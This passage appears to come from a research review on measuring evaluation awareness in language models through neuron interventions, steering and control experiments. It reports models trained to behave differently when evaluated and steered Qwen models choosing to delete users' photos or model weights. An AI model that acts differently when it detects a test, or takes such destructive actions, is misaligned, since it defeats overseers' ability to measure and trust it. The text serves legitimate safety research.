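Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured an overlap of this kind in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in the model's written reasoning that mentioned a test and sentences that didn't. When they fixed these neurons at their average values from the sentences that didn't mention a test, the model mentioned tests less often and also refused less often.

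Refusals might have fallen because the final answer depends on the missing text about a test, because the intervention weakens unspoken awareness of being tested, or because the neurons promote refusal directly. To separate these causes, Feng and colleagues compared three conditions on 440 questions, with three runs of each. The first was a normal run, the second fixed the neurons, and the third fixed the neurons but restored their layers' output along a known refusal direction to what it would have been without the intervention. The difference between the second and third conditions is the effect of the refusal component. They divided the rest of the change according to whether the normal run had mentioned a test.

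The missing text accounted for 4–10% of the fall in refusals, with confidence intervals that included zero, and the refusal component accounted for 48–57%. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on how much unspoken awareness contributed in runs that never mentioned a test, because it also includes any other internal changes. In a separate comparison limited to questions where neither run mentioned a test, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 0.565 to 0.464, while fixing matched random neurons lowered it to 0.545.

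About half of the effect therefore need not pass through awareness, but awareness could still be involved in that half. If the neurons become active because the model has recognised a test, and their fixed output weights then promote refusal, recognition is causing refusal through those weights. Settling this would require knowing what activates the neurons in a normal run.

The result also depends on how many neurons are fixed. On a benchmark of harmful tasks, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of a test but left refusals close to their normal rate. Stopping there would have suggested that awareness of being tested had little effect on refusals. But fixing more neurons lowered refusals further, although mentions were already close to zero. This may be because the smaller intervention left some unspoken awareness intact, or because the extra neurons affect refusals in other ways.

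### Removals that could not have worked

A null result is informative only if the experiment would have detected an effect if there were one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its usual assistant character and other characters it plays. In a preliminary check, for which they give no figures, ablating a single sparse autoencoder feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it. They give two reasons. The autoencoder may split one representation among several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model also reads the same information at several tokens, so it can recover at one position what the researcher removed at another.

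Danilov and colleagues therefore steered features up and down instead of ablating them. This can detect a feature that shares its function with others, but it also makes false positives more likely. When they steered along 50 random directions in each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 had effects consistent enough to pass the first screen. As the dormant unit showed, a part that can change behaviour when steered may also not affect it in a normal run.

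An experiment can also fail because the behaviour is absent to begin with. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction associated with pain in 25 open models. They then offered Qwen 2.5 models buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. The models pressed these buttons in 51–94% of trials after being steered along this direction or fine-tuned, compared with 0–5% for unsteered models. Removing the direction from an unsteered model could therefore lower the rate by at most five percentage points, and not at all where it was already zero. As with GPT-2's failed sums, a null result would provide almost no evidence about what the direction can do.

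Tests of awareness measure whether bad behaviour increases when researchers suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, so a starting rate of zero leaves plenty of room for an increase. But the rate will rise only if that recognition was holding back a tendency to misbehave and the suppression is strong enough to release it. If the rate stays at zero, the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the suppression may not have worked.

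A positive control separates these explanations by applying the same method to a model known to show the effect. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on models deliberately trained to act differently when they are being evaluated. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that the method can work in at least one such model. Steering made the model behave in tests more as it does in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation.

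Suppose a model trained in this way misbehaves in 60% of scenarios when it believes it is deployed and in none when it recognises a test. If suppression raises the rate in tests to 45%, it recovers three quarters of the hidden misbehaviour. Researchers then apply the method to the model they care about and see no misbehaviour on 100 randomly chosen prompts. With 95% confidence, the true rate under suppression is below about 3%. If the method works equally well on both models, recognising the test prevents misbehaviour in at most about 4% of such scenarios (3% divided by 0.75).

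It is a strong assumption that suppression works equally well in the positive control and the target model, because deliberate training may create one simple representation of being tested, while an ordinary model may have several. The control should therefore be as similar to the target model as possible, and the test should use the same kind of vectors, layers and measure of behaviour. The earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to a suitable control, since suppression increased its misbehaviour considerably. But nobody knew beforehand how much of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests, so it can't show what fraction the method misses.

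### What would count against a claim of use

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for claims that a model uses a particular internal variable. In the experiments, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that names a wrong answer. In three models, the hint made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. The experiments test whether the model uses its representation of the hint again when it later explains its answer.

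Researchers often support such claims by showing that a few components account for an effect, that patching activations from one run into another changes the output, or that a direction predicts the variable. Eftekharizadeh argues that each of these could happen even if the variable's identity played no part. The proposed remedy is a control that goes through the same procedure but carries no information about the variable. The evidence for use is then

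specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

If the difference is not reliably in the predicted direction, the experiment has not supported the claim.

The control for a direction is another direction fitted to the same data with the labels scrambled. In one model, the real direction predicted the hint very well (R² = 0.95) and passed a weaker control by having a larger effect than a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, and the real direction failed this stricter control.

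None of the controls for the Claude models is quite this strict. The unrelated sentence pairs come closest, because the researchers built control vectors from them in the same way as the real ones. A stricter scrambled-label control would use the same test-related prompts but randomly swap which prompt in each pair is labelled as the test.

Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each intervention changes the activations, because vectors of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. A fourth model satisfied the main criterion on one measure, but the result is hard to interpret because the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment also has a poorly matched control. Its random features matched the other features in length, but the sentence-pair vectors varied in length, so the random features are a poor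 control for those vectors.

Under this standard, if an intervention fails its control, we can conclude only that the model's use of the variable is "not established". Failing to show that awareness of being tested affects the behaviour is therefore not evidence that it has no effect, because the model might use the variable through another direction, a non-linear code or components that nobody tested.

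According to the proposal, unchanged text also does not prove that there was no effect, for the same reason that accuracy can stay the same when log-probability changes. This applies to the honeypot experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model always chose its most probable next token. A vector that left the count of misaligned actions at zero may still have raised the probability of such actions.
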